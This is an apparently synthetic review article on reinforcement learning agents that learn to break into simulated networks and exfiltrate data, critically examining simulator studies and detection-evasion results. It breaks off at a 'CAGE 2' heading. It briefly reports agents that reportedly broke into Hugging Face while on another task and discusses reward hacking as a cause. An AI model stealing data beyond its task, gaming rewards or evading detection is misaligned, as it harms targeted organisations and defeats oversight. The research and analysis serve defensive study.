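# Reinforcement learning agents that steal data: simulated networks, test ranges and real incidents

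## What the agents are, where they train and what counts as theft

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Researchers have used RL for board games, video games and robots, and since about 2019 some have also used it to train programs that attack computer networks, mostly in simulations that award points for taking over a machine or moving a file out of the network.

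These agents usually serve a defensive purpose. Organisations pay specialists to attack their networks and report the weak spots, which is known as red-teaming. *CyGIL* (2021), which describes a training environment for such attacks, notes that red-teaming takes a lot of expertise and time. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) presents automated attackers as a way to do the same work faster and more widely. Researchers call the attacking program the red agent and the defending program the blue agent. The attackers now also include language-model agents, which are large language models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps. Some of these have taken data from real organisations.

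### How an agent learns from reward

At each step, an RL agent picks an action and gets back a reward, which is a single number, and an observation, which is whatever it can see of its surroundings. The state is the complete condition of those surroundings. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, consider it reasonable to assume that attackers and defenders both see only part of the state. They could hardly see all of it in a large network. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, point out that one workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of state.

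The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it observes, and learning means changing that rule. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent succeeds, fails or reaches a step limit. The network then returns to its starting state and the agent tries again.

*Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which an agent starts with control of one machine and has to reach a central server whose administrator rights give access to the rest of the network. The agent earns 100 points for reaching the server. It loses 1 point for every machine that carries out an action, or 8 if it lacks the information the action needs. A run can last at most 80 steps. The best run takes six steps and scores 92. A failed run scores −80 or worse.

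Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. By the same arithmetic, it is worth about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps, so a discount factor that causes no problems in a short game would make the reward for a long intrusion almost worthless.

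Many RL methods learn action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Given good estimates, the policy is simply to take the action with the highest value. Q-learning corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Value spreads backwards from the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*'s example of a three-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the end, the last move gets a value of 1 in the first episode, the move before it 0.9 in the second, and the first move 0.81 in the third. In a theft task, the same process would attach value first to sending the data out, then to finding it, then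 to the break-in, even if the earlier steps brought no reward themselves.

A table of values is enough for three cells, but larger networks have far more states. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* that a practice network of 11 machines has about 7.8 × 10¹⁷ possible states. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The target is computed with an older, frozen copy of the network, because a target that shifts with every update can make learning unstable. RL that uses a neural network to choose actions or estimate their value is called deep RL.

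It is also possible to adjust the policy directly. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, training moves the network's weights θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E [ Σ ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a) ], where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

J is the expected return. V(s) is the average return from state s under the current policy, and the advantage A is how much better an action is than that average. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Actor-critic methods train an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates V. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as a widely used example. PPO also limits how far the policy can shift in one update.

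### From a foothold to stolen data

Intrusions tend to follow a common order, and most simulators copy it. The attacker first needs a foothold, a machine under its control, which it may get by deceiving an employee. Next comes discovery, when the attacker finds out which other machines exist and what they run. It then spreads to other machines, often using passwords or extra privileges picked up on the way, which is called lateral movement. At some point the attacker finds data, and moving that data out without permission is called exfiltration.

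NetSecGame, the simulator that Ondřej and colleagues use, gives the agent five types of action: scan a network, list a machine's services, take over a machine through a service, look for data, and exfiltrate data. To exfiltrate a data item, the agent must have found it and must control both the machine that sends it and the machine that receives it. With 11 machines, four networks, 13 services and five data items, there are 1,034 distinct actions, but the agent can take only a small share of them at any one step.

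Many attack tasks end before the agent has to move any data out of the network. In Li and colleagues' game, the agent wins when it reaches the central server, and in one test by Saika and colleagues, the agent wins by taking control of eight machines. These results are about gaining control, so they are only indirect evidence about theft.

Cyber espionage means obtaining secrets from computers without permission, usually while staying unnoticed. It requires more than theft does, because a spy inside a real organisation has to judge which of a great many files are worth the risk of taking. In a simulator, the designer has normally made that judgement beforehand. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the reward for a step as the value of any newly captured machine minus the cost of the action. The designer sets those values, for instance by giving a high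 one to a machine that is supposed to hold sensitive documents. The agent learns which machines earn rewards, but it never weighs one document against another because the simulation contains none.

The other difficulty, staying unnoticed, has received more attention. Cody, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Exfiltration Paths Using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs*, assume the theft has already happened and reward the agent for choosing routes out of the network where detection is less likely. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), a Q-learning agent trained to exfiltrate data reached its goal in 70% of runs but went undetected in only 37%. The exact figures reflect the assumptions of experts, who supplied the starting odds of success and detection, but the gap still illustrates that an agent can be much better at stealing data than at avoiding detection.

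The timescale of real attacks is harder to reproduce. Hicks and colleagues observe that the most persistent attackers may gain access to a network months or years before they act on it, while short episodes push RL agents towards quick wins. An agent trained only on 80-step games has had no opportunity to learn to wait that long.

### Three situations that look alike

A report that an AI system stole data can describe quite different events.

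In a simulator, an agent such as the one in *Catch Me If You Can* steals because its designers reward it for stealing. Nobody loses anything, and the result is evidence of what an agent can learn to do under that simulator's rules, but not of an inclination to steal, since the task rewards only theft.

In a real attack, a person may tell a general-purpose model to break into an organisation and take its data. The intention is then the person's, and an account of the attack needs to explain how much of the work the model did, how often the person had to step in, and why the model complied. According to Saika and colleagues, language-model agents may comply for several steps of an attack and then abruptly refuse to go on.

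An agent may also steal while working on some other task, without being asked to. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 are an example. One possible cause is reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. If a task rewards only a correct final answer, copying the answer from somebody else's server earns the same reward as working it out. But an unplanned theft does not prove reward hacking, because vague instructions or a mistaken assumption that a real machine was part of the exercise could have the same result. Whether the agent can carry out such a theft depends largely on the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to limit what it can reach.

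### Simulators, emulators, cyber ranges and live networks

The places where agents train and take tests form a rough scale of realism, and cost rises along it.

A simulator models a network abstractly, with no real machines or traffic. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) explains that in CybORG, a common simulator for training defenders, the network consists of software objects, and an attack changes the variables stored in them. This is fast and takes little computing power, but it leaves out a great deal. Li and colleagues note that real attackers may choose among more than ten ways of exploring a network, while a simulator offers a single action called "network discovery". Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent can learn to rely on artefacts, which are quirks of the simulator that do not exist anywhere else.

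An emulator is a network of virtual machines running real software. Training in one is slow because every action has to run on those machines and the whole network has to be reset after each episode. On one task, Li and colleagues found that learning the best policy took between 7 and 20 days in their emulator and, on average, between 6 and 26 minutes in a simulator, depending on the algorithm. These figures somewhat understate the time the simulator required, because it was built from recordings made in the emulator, and collecting enough of those took about as long as training there. They reduced the total time by alternating between the two, with 35.5 hours in the emulator, then brief training in a simulator built from recordings of those hours, and returns to the emulator in between.

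A cyber range is a realistic practice network for testing attackers or defenders, human or automated. Like an emulator, it may consist of virtual machines, so the two differ partly in purpose. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) used a range belonging to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Their network had 37 virtual machines for purchasing spare parts, storing salaries and other functions, and simulated users generated ordinary activity. An automated attacker needed about two hours to reach its goals when nobody defended the network. At that rate, a thousand episodes run one after another would take about 83 days. The team trained its defending agents in a simulator and used the range only to test them.

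On a live network, the machines, the users and any damage are real. RL agents learn by making many mistakes, and Saika and colleagues consider it unsafe to train them on an organisation's working systems and too expensive to build a faithful replica of every target network. Much of what is known about agents on live networks therefore comes from incidents.

Hicks and colleagues separate the accuracy of the virtual network from the accuracy of the learning problem built on it, meaning what the agent observes, which actions it has, how time passes and what earns reward. The task can be unrealistic even in an emulator full of real software, for example if the agent receives information that no real attacker or defender would have.

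### Small networks and language models

RL plays a different role in the two main kinds of agent. The agents in the simulator studies are mostly small neural networks that start with random weights and a fixed set of actions, and learn about intrusion only from their training episodes. Hicks and colleagues consider this independence from human knowledge an advantage, since attackers often exploit the assumptions of a system's designers. Saika and colleagues write that the drawback is brittleness, because the agent fits itself to one computer network's layout and does much worse when the layout changes.

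Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and finally train it by RL. In Yang and colleagues' standard description, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each new token is an action, the model is the policy, and an episode is one complete response. The reward usually comes only at the end, and γ is commonly 1, so there is no discount. Episodes are longer when the model uses tools, because its output also includes commands and the state also includes what the machines return.

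When training a large model, many developers also drop the critic, which is typically another large model that takes up as much memory as the first. Instead, they often sample several responses to the same prompt and compare each one's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the above-average responses more likely.

A language model has learned from a great deal of writing about computers before RL begins, which makes it harder to say what RL contributed. The language-model agents in the experiment by Ondřej and colleagues received prompts but no training on the game, so their success is evidence about language models rather than about learning to steal through reward.

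### What each kind of evidence can answer

Simulator experiments can show whether reward is enough for an agent to learn the whole sequence from foothold to exfiltration. Interpreting them requires knowing how much the designers supplied, such as the available actions, the location of the goal or the odds that an attack works. Experiments that add detection or a defender are closer to espionage because they can measure how often the data leaves without an alarm. Moving an agent to a network it has not seen tests transfer, meaning whether it learned something about intrusion or memorised one layout.

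The useful comparison for language models trained on security tasks is between the same model before and after RL. Tests on emulated networks and cyber ranges run current models against real software. Their results depend heavily on whether anyone was defending the network, what hints the model had and how many attempts it got.

Incidents, unlike controlled experiments, have no control group. When an agent oversteps during training or testing, investigators need to establish its task, the limits its operators set, what it took and whether it had any sign that the target was real. In attacks on real organisations, the hardest fact to establish is likely to be how much of the work the person did and how much the model did, particularly where the only account comes from a company with an interest in how the incident is described.

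## Experiments in which agents learn to steal data in simulated networks

Most experiments on simulated data theft date from before 2025 and used tables of values or small neural networks, so they are an outdated guide to what the best current systems can do. They are still useful for testing whether reward alone can teach an agent to get from a foothold to stolen data. The designers of a simulator have to write down everything they give the agent, so readers can check how much it had left to learn.

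### How a simulated network works

In 2018, Jonathon Schwartz, a student at the University of Queensland, wanted to train RL agents to attack networks but found no free simulator for this, so he built the Network Attack Simulator (NASim). He described it in his thesis, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*.

A NASim network is essentially a set of lists recording which machines belong to which subnet (a group of machines that can communicate freely), which subnets are connected, which services each machine runs and what traffic the firewalls allow between subnets. A service is a program that accepts connections from other machines. Every service in NASim is vulnerable to one attack, and the designer sets that attack's cost and probability of success. In one of Schwartz's examples, the attacks on three services have success probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

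For each machine, the state records whether the agent controls it, whether the agent can reach it, and whether each service is present, absent or unknown. With M machines and E services, the services alone allow 3^(M×E) combinations, or about 1.5 × 10³⁸ for 16 machines and five services.

A scan changes "unknown" to "present" or "absent". An attack works if the agent can reach the machine, the machine runs the service, the firewall lets the traffic through and a random draw succeeds. NASim then marks the machine as controlled and the machines in neighbouring subnets as reachable. Because no real software runs, the simulator could carry out between about 17,000 and 126,000 actions per second on a laptop, depending on the network. By comparison, Schwartz managed about four scans per second between two virtual machines, and a single attack took three to five seconds.

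Microsoft released another widely used simulator, CyberBattleSim, in April 2021. It models lateral movement, in which an agent that already controls one machine spreads to others on the network. The agent has to discover the layout of the network, which Schwartz had given his agents in full. The designer plants vulnerabilities on particular machines and specifies when each one applies, how likely an attack on it is to succeed and what the agent gains, such as a leaked password or control of the machine. The agent can attack the machine it is on, attack another machine, or connect to another machine. Its reward is the value of the machines it takes over, and a database server is worth more than a test machine.

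In one example network, the shortest way to take over the whole network takes about 20 actions. People playing it for the first time needed about 50, and an agent choosing at random took about 500 in one run. On a similar benchmark, Q-learning reached the human level within 50 attempts, while some other methods still performed poorly. Microsoft found that learning was hard because there were so many possible actions and because the agents typically had no memory in which to keep a password until it became useful.

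CyberBattleSim runs no attack code either. Microsoft acknowledges that this makes the simulation simplistic but also regards it as a safeguard, because nobody can point a trained agent directly at a real system.

### Why scanning becomes worth doing

In Schwartz's version of NASim, an agent loses one point for each scan and earns nothing from it. An agent trained to maximize only its next reward would never scan. A Q-learning agent learns to scan because the reward for reaching the goal raises its estimates of the value of the earlier actions that led there.

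Suppose that a theft takes five steps, all of which are certain to work. Each step costs 1 point, the completed theft earns 100, and the discount factor is 0.9. The last step is worth 100 − 1 = 99. Every earlier step is worth its own cost plus 0.9 times the value of the step that follows:

| Step | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Send the data out | −1 + 100 | 99 |
| Find the data | −1 + 0.9 × 99 | 88.1 |
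| Take control of the machine | −1 + 0.9 × 88.1 | 78.3 |
| List the machine's services | −1 + 0.9 × 78.3 | 69.5 |
| Scan the network | −1 + 0.9 × 69.5 | 61.5 |

The scan is worth 61.5 points because it lets the agent list the machine's services, which is then worth 69.5. Scanning again would be worth only −1 + 0.9 × 69.5 = 61.5, since the agent would lose another point and be no closer to the data. An agent with accurate values therefore scans once and then lists the services, even though nobody has told it that scanning comes before theft.

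The values stay inaccurate until the agent reaches the goal for the first time, which happens only by luck. Designers can shorten the wait by rewarding steps along the way. *Hacking Distributed Energy Resource Power Plant Infrastructure using Reinforcement Learning* (Fragkos and Jones, 2026) did this in a NASim model of a solar power plant, giving agents 50 points for a successful scan of a machine's services or running programs and 100 for gaining administrator rights. Such rewards speed up learning, but they also mean that the designers, not the agent, have worked out that scanning is useful.

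### How much better than chance

Schwartz tested his agents on three networks, each with five services and 16 machines, two of which supposedly held sensitive documents. An agent gained 10 points for capturing each of these two and lost 1 point for every action. Capturing both took at least three successful attacks, so the best possible score was 17. He trained two agents that used tables of values, and one DQN, for two minutes each. On every network, the best run of each trained agent scored between 15 and 17.

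Efficiency is the clearest sign that the agents learned. The best run by an agent acting at random on the simplest network scored −49. Success rates are less informative. On that network, the random agent captured both machines in 97% of test runs, because it had up to 500 steps to do so, while one of the trained agents succeeded in only 90%. On the other two networks, the random agent succeeded in 53% and 40% of runs, and the trained agents in at least 97%.

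With training still limited to two minutes, the DQN and one of the table-based agents got rapidly worse on networks of more than 18 machines. The other table-based agent maintained its performance up to 33 machines but did worse than random play at 43. Schwartz expected longer training to help, at least up to a point. When he varied the number of services in a network of 18 machines, the DQN did little better than random play.

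Fragkos and Jones, who work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, made a similar comparison in their model power plant. It has five machines, three of which form a sensitive subnet that the attacker has to reach through the others. They trained a DQN and a Deep SARSA agent. Deep SARSA is a close relative of DQN that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, where DQN assumes the best available one. The comparison methods were random play and brute force, which works through all possible actions in order. The number of actions needed was:

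| Objective | Trained agents | Random | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a subnet | 2 | 12 | 52 |
| Scan the sensitive machines | 22 to 28 | over 200 | over 200 |
| Gain administrator rights on them | about 25 or fewer | over 400 | about 188 |

According to the abstract, both untrained methods took over 200 actions, but this is true of only some of these comparisons. The trained agents still had a large advantage, but the untrained methods were easy to beat because neither uses what a scan has revealed. A simple script that attacked whatever service it had just found would have been a much harder test. The trained agents had also practised for thousands of rounds on the same network used for the test, so they could have memorised a sequence of actions that worked.

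The DQN that comes with NASim failed to converge, meaning its performance never settled, so Fragkos and Jones had to change how it explored. One of the sensitive machines is the plant's data store, but the task ends once the agent has administrator rights, so no data leaves the plant.

### An agent that completes the theft

In some experiments, the agent's explicit goal was to find or extract data. Chaudhary, O'Brien and Xu (2020), in *Automated Post-Breach Penetration Testing through Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to explore a compromised network and find sensitive files. In 2024, *Reinforcement learning-based autonomous attacker to uncover computer network vulnerabilities* reported on agents trained in CyberBattleSim to attack machines and extract confidential information. Two refinements of DQN outperformed the original. None of the three kinds of action Microsoft described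 for CyberBattleSim sends data out of the network, so "extract" probably means little more than reaching the information.

*Catch Me If You Can*, by Bandhana, Lukáš, Garcia and Kroupa, includes the last step of the theft, sending the data to an outside server. The simulated organisation has five office computers and five servers behind a router that also acts as a firewall. The attacker already controls an office computer and knows the outside server's address. It has the same five types of action as in NetSecGame. It needs at least five successful actions to complete the theft and can take at most 25 actions.

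The rewards and discount factor are the same as in the worked example, but if the defender detects an action, the agent loses 50 points and the episode ends. The defender is a set of fixed probabilities, so it does not learn or make decisions.

The team compared three versions of Q-learning, all of which store values in tables. Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of actions that happened to turn out well, because it takes the maximum of its uncertain estimates. Double Q-learning keeps two tables and uses each to correct the other. "Naive" Q-learning takes a weighted average of the old value and the new estimate.

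There were three scenarios. In the first, the attacker always started on the same computer and the data was always on the same server. The second randomised the starting computer, and the third randomised the target server as well. The percentages of episodes in which the agent reached the goal, followed by those in which the defender detected it, were:

| Scenario | Random play | Q-learning | Naive Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
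|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start and target | 0.48 / 99.58 | 66.4 / 40.4 | 66.91 / 40.19 | 74.0 / 33.0 |
| Random start | 0.34 / 99.48 | 65.4 / 39.27 | 54.27 / 50.78 | 68.9 / 36.8 |
| Random start and target | not tested | 53.3 / 53 | 61.8 / 44.1 | 64.9 / 41.7 |

In the first scenario, every trained agent completed the theft in about two thirds of episodes or more, compared with about one in 200 for random play. The trained agents also did well when the starting point and target varied, although they had trained under those conditions.

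The results don't clearly support the team's conclusion that double Q-learning is the better method. The "naive Q-learning" agent used ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.2, since its formula gives the old value a weight of 0.8 and the new estimate a weight of 0.2. The agent labelled "Q-learning" used a rate of 0.3. These two nearly identical agents differed by 11 percentage points in the second scenario and by 8.5 in the opposite direction in the third. Some of the first gap may be due to training length, since the naive agent had half as many episodes in that scenario. Double Q-learning led the better of the two by only 3.5 points in the second scenario and 3.1 in the third.

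Double Q-learning also had an advantage unrelated to its two tables. All the agents took some random actions to explore. The other two did so 20% of the time throughout, but double Q-learning gradually reduced its rate to 5%. If the team measured success while the agents were still exploring, the lower rate alone would have led to fewer mistakes.

### Do the odds add up?

The odds printed in *Catch Me If You Can* do not fit its results. According to the text, the defender can detect any action with the stated probability. Even if all five actions worked at the first attempt, the chance of completing them unnoticed would be

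0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.27.

Because actions sometimes fail and the agent has to repeat them, the true limit would be about 21%, so no amount of learning could produce a success rate of 74%.

A possible explanation is that the simulator checked for detection only when an action failed. This is an inference from the numbers, and the paper does not describe such a rule. Taking control of a machine, for example, works 70% of the time. In the other 30%, the defender would notice with a probability of 0.4, and otherwise the agent could try again. Its chance of eventually taking control unnoticed would be 0.7 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.6), or 0.85. The same calculation for each action gives:

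| Action | Success | Detection | Completed unnoticed if every attempt is risky | Completed unnoticed if only failures are risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the network | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| List services | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Take control | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Find data | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Send data out | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| All five | | | 0.21 | 0.77 |

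On this reading, the maximum is about 77%, and the best agent came close to it. The simulated network would also be much easier to steal data from than the description suggests, because a successful break-in would never set off an alarm.

The success and detection rates are also inconsistent with each other. An episode should end in one or the other, but the two percentages add up to roughly 105 to 107 for every trained agent. The excess over 100 is about a tenth of the success rate, and the final action has a 0.1 probability of being detected. The team may therefore have counted an episode under both headings when the last transfer succeeded and the defender noticed it. But then the defender could detect at least one kind of successful action, which does not fit the first explanation. Settling the matter would require the original code.

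According to the paper's conclusion, the agent went undetected in 37% of runs. In the results, however, 36.8% is the share of runs in which the defender detected it, and the introduction also gives a detection rate below 40%. The figure in the conclusion therefore appears to be reversed. If so, the agent went undetected in roughly 63% of runs, and the experiment does not show that it was much better at stealing data than at hiding.

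These limitations make the percentages a poor basis for estimating how often an AI agent would get away with stealing data from a real network. The finding that the agents learned to put the five steps in order still holds.

### Finding a way out

An attacker may need to take data out of a network by a different route from the one used to get in, and Cody and colleagues studied the route out separately. Their simulated company network has 26 machines in nine subnets. They represented it as an attack graph, a map of which machines an attacker could reach from which others by exploiting known weaknesses. Each attack succeeds with a probability of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on its complexity rating in a public scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

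The agent starts on a machine deep inside the network and earns 100 points for reaching any of three internet-connected machines. It loses a point for each step and receives further penalties for attacking or scanning machines that a company is likely to watch closely. It loses 6 points for attacking a machine that handles logins, 4 for one that provides data services and 2 for one that provides security or ordinary services. The penalty for a scan is one point lower in each case. These penalties reflect the idea that an experienced attacker cannot see the defences but can guess where they are.

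The team first tried DQN, which did not converge. They then used advantage actor-critic (A2C) and a "double agent" in which one A2C agent decides where to go and another decides how to attack. Both methods converged within 1,000 episodes. To find the three best routes, the team let the agent find one, removed the exit it had used, and repeated the search. They did this with the penalties multiplied by 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, to represent attackers with different attitudes to risk.

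The double agent found the following routes, all of which start from machine (6,0). The first number is the subnet and the second the machine, and the reward comes after the semicolon:

| Rank | Penalties × 0.7 | Penalties × 1.0 | Penalties × 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | (3,0) → (2,0); 57.8 | (3,2) → (1,0); 62 | (3,0) → (1,0); 68.3 |
| Second | (3,2) → (1,0); 46.9 | (3,0) → (2,0); 24 | (3,2) → (1,0); 33.1 |
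| Third | (3,0) → (1,1) → (4,0); 41.3 | (3,2) → (1,0) → (4,0); 17 | (3,2) → (1,0) → (4,0); −6.1 |

The security expert who designed the network had secretly planted two configuration errors like ones that real attackers have exploited. One was on machine (3,2), which ran a highly sensitive service for managing encryption keys but was placed among ordinary servers. Cody and colleagues report that the agents passed through this machine more than any other, and conclude that the agents had identified the error.

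The evidence for this is thin. Machine (3,2) appears in five of the nine routes, but its neighbour (3,0) appears in the other four. The team did not repeat the experiment on a network without the error, so we cannot tell whether the error attracted the agent or (3,2) was on the way. They also do not report whether the agents found the other one.

The ranking is somewhat unreliable. With the heaviest penalties, the best and second-best routes both end at (1,0), although the procedure should have removed that exit after the first search. The route through (3,2) to (1,0) also earned more with standard penalties than with light ones, because the agent took 11 steps with standard penalties and 19 with light ones. The rewards therefore depend partly on the efficiency of a particular run, not only on the quality of the route.

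A more basic limitation is that the simulation contains no data. "Exfiltration" succeeds when the agent gains full administrator control of an exit machine. Cody and colleagues note that they ignore the volume of data and the speed of transfer, which they consider a reasonable approximation for a small amount of critical data. It would not be reasonable for a large database, because the transfer itself might expose the theft.

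*Enhancing Exfiltration Path Analysis Using Reinforcement Learning* (Rishu, Kakkar and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by a team that included several of the same researchers, added the amount of data to be stolen, which the earlier work had left out. The agent has to move 10,000 megabytes. It can upload quickly, upload slowly or wait, and simulated firewalls raise an alarm if the traffic exceeds certain limits. An alarm cuts off the machine, and the agent loses all the reward it has earned there. The agent learned to finish the transfer in an average of 389 steps on a network of 56 machines and 670 steps on one of 1,444. The larger network had about 26 times as many machines, but the transfer took less than twice as many steps, presumably because the agent had learned its way through one fixed network and could ignore most of it.

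Some runs were far worse than average. On the larger network, the mean reward was 8,252, but the worst run ended at −51,249 and the longest took 9,493 steps. A spy could not have many runs like these and remain unnoticed. The theft now takes time and carries a risk, but the simulation still represents the stolen data only as a number that counts down to zero.

### Choosing among real attack tools

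Maeda and Mimura (2021), in *Automating post-exploitation with deep reinforcement learning*, came closer to real software by training an agent to choose among the modules of an existing attack toolkit, so its actions correspond to working programs. Post-exploitation is everything an attacker does after getting in. The agent's input is only ten parameters, such as the type of account it has captured. Maeda and Mimura compared three learning algorithms, A2C, Q-learning and SARSA, and A2C gained reward most efficiently. In a test network, the A2C agent then obtained administrator rights over the domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions for the whole network.

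Cody and colleagues describe Maeda and Mimura's work as deep RL applied to exfiltration. However, the result Maeda and Mimura report in their abstract is control of the domain controller, which would make theft much easier but is not theft. Cody and colleagues object that the ten parameters contain little about the layout of the network, so a defender cannot easily tell which route the agent took or which weakness to fix. They grant that the approach is a highly automated way of actually carrying out an attack, which their own method is not.

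Maeda and Mimura's agent shows that a learned policy can direct real tools, at least in a test network. The agent chose which module of the toolkit to use next, and the modules did the technical work.

### What a simulated theft is evidence of

Weak evidence is common in this field. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 prominent papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep RL to security, including six on penetration testing. It checked for 11 methodological pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper, with at least two in every paper. Two thirds of the papers did not adequately examine how much results varied between training runs. The review excluded methods based on tables of values, such as those in *Catch Me If You Can*, but that paper has the same problem because its published results give one figure per agent and no spread across runs.

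Results can vary widely between training runs. McFadden and colleagues took an existing agent that looks for weaknesses in websites and retrained it 20 times. It found 75% of the weaknesses on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 91%. If ordinary variation is close to that large, a lead of three or four percentage points in a single comparison means little.

Half of the papers also failed to show fully that the improvement came from the learned policy and not from information or abilities that the designers had built in. This matters especially for theft. In *Catch Me If You Can*, every service has a weakness the agent can exploit, every machine can connect to the internet, and the agent keeps everything it gains until the episode ends. The agent also has only the five actions that the theft requires, which makes its problem much easier than that of an intruder who could type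 anything.

Within those limits, the experiments show that reward can teach an agent to order the steps of a theft without any examples of human attacks. They also let researchers use few resources to compare learning methods or see how a change in a network's layout affects an attacker. They are less suited to estimating the danger from a real system, because the simulations assume away the most difficult parts of an intrusion. In *Catch Me If You Can*, for example, the designers set an attempt to take control of a machine to succeed 70% of the time, and the agent never has to find a weakness or write the code that exploits it.

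## Experiments that add detection and a defender

The simulated networks in the experiments above hardly react to an intruder. Where they include detection, it mostly only deducts points from the attacker or ends the episode. A real organisation can disconnect a machine, reset it or plant a decoy, and an attacker who triggers such a response may lose access before finding anything worth stealing.

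Researchers have therefore added blue agents, which defend the network, to their simulators. In most of these experiments, only the defender learns and the attacker follows a script, so the results provide much more evidence about defenders that learn than about attackers that learn to steal data.

### Two agents in one network

When a red and a blue agent share a network, the result of each action depends on what the other side does. For the attacker, the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′ is

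P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_B(b | o_B) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum runs over the defender's possible actions b, and π_B(b | o_B) is the probability that the defender chooses b after observing o_B. Whenever the defender learns, π_B changes, and so do the odds that the attacker estimated during training. The defender has the same problem when the attacker learns.

Suppose a break-in always works and earns the attacker 100 points unless the defender has set a trap, in which case the attacker loses 80. If the defender sets traps 20% of the time, an attempt is worth an average of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 80 = 64 points. If the defender learns to set traps 60% of the time, an attempt is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 80 = −8 points. The attacker will keep attacking, and losing points on average, until it has corrected its estimate of what an attempt is worth.

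The attacker knows only what it has discovered, and the defender works from alerts, some of them triggered by ordinary users. Many designs also make the game zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. This is a simplification, since resetting a healthy server harms the organisation without helping the attacker.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025) trains one DQN to attack and another to defend in a zero-sum game. The network is a single machine with 10 to 15 ports (numbered entry points for traffic), of which three to seven are vulnerable. The attacker breaks in by sending enough requests, at least 300, to a vulnerable port. The defender can limit traffic, close a port, set a trap or wait, and it loses points for blocking legitimate users.

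With the trap probability at 60%, the attacker's win rate was near zero. At 0%, the attacker won more often. The defender could still hold it back by limiting traffic, but this harmed legitimate users more. It isn't clear what this probability measures. In the rules, it is the chance that the attacker's scan reveals the trap, but in the discussion of the results, a higher value means a stronger trap. Shahid and colleagues also attribute the defender's success to its view of past traffic across all ports. That is plausible, but they report no comparison with a defender that sees less.

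A simpler explanation for the attacker's loss may be that its settings gave it little reason to persist, even against an undefended machine. The attacker loses 0.25 points per attempt and earns 100 for a successful break-in. If every attempt sends one request, it loses 75 points by the time it reaches 300 requests and the full 100 by 400. With its discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 100 that is 300 steps away is worth about 0.00002.

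The team found that training was unstable when both agents learned at once. It recommends training them in turns or training each one against a varied pool of opponents.

### An early defender with a high success rate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber System Defense under Dynamic Adversarial Uncertainties* (2023), Dutta, Chatterjee and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, trained defenders against multi-stage attacks. They represented an attack as a path through 15 techniques. The defender had 23 actions. It could do nothing, remove the programs behind the attacker's last move, or choose one of 21 ways to block a possible next move. Its alerts were incomplete and sometimes wrong.

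The team compared four deep RL methods, and DQN did best. PNNL's *Cybersecurity Defenders Are Expanding Their AI Toolbox* (2023) gives its results against attacks it had not met in training:

| Attacker | Stopped midway | Stopped by the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Least sophisticated | 79% | 93% |
| Moderately sophisticated | 82% | 95% |
| Most sophisticated | 57% | 84% |

The most sophisticated attacker therefore reached its goal in 16% of attacks. That figure includes attacks that succeeded by encrypting data or knocking a machine offline, as well as thefts. The attackers followed preset strategies and did not learn. They also gave up after repeated failures, which counted as a win for the defender, whereas a patient spy could come back a month later. Arnab Bhattacharya, a member of the team, said that AI can defend well against a specific strategy but is less good at anticipating everything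 an adversary might try.

### CAGE 2

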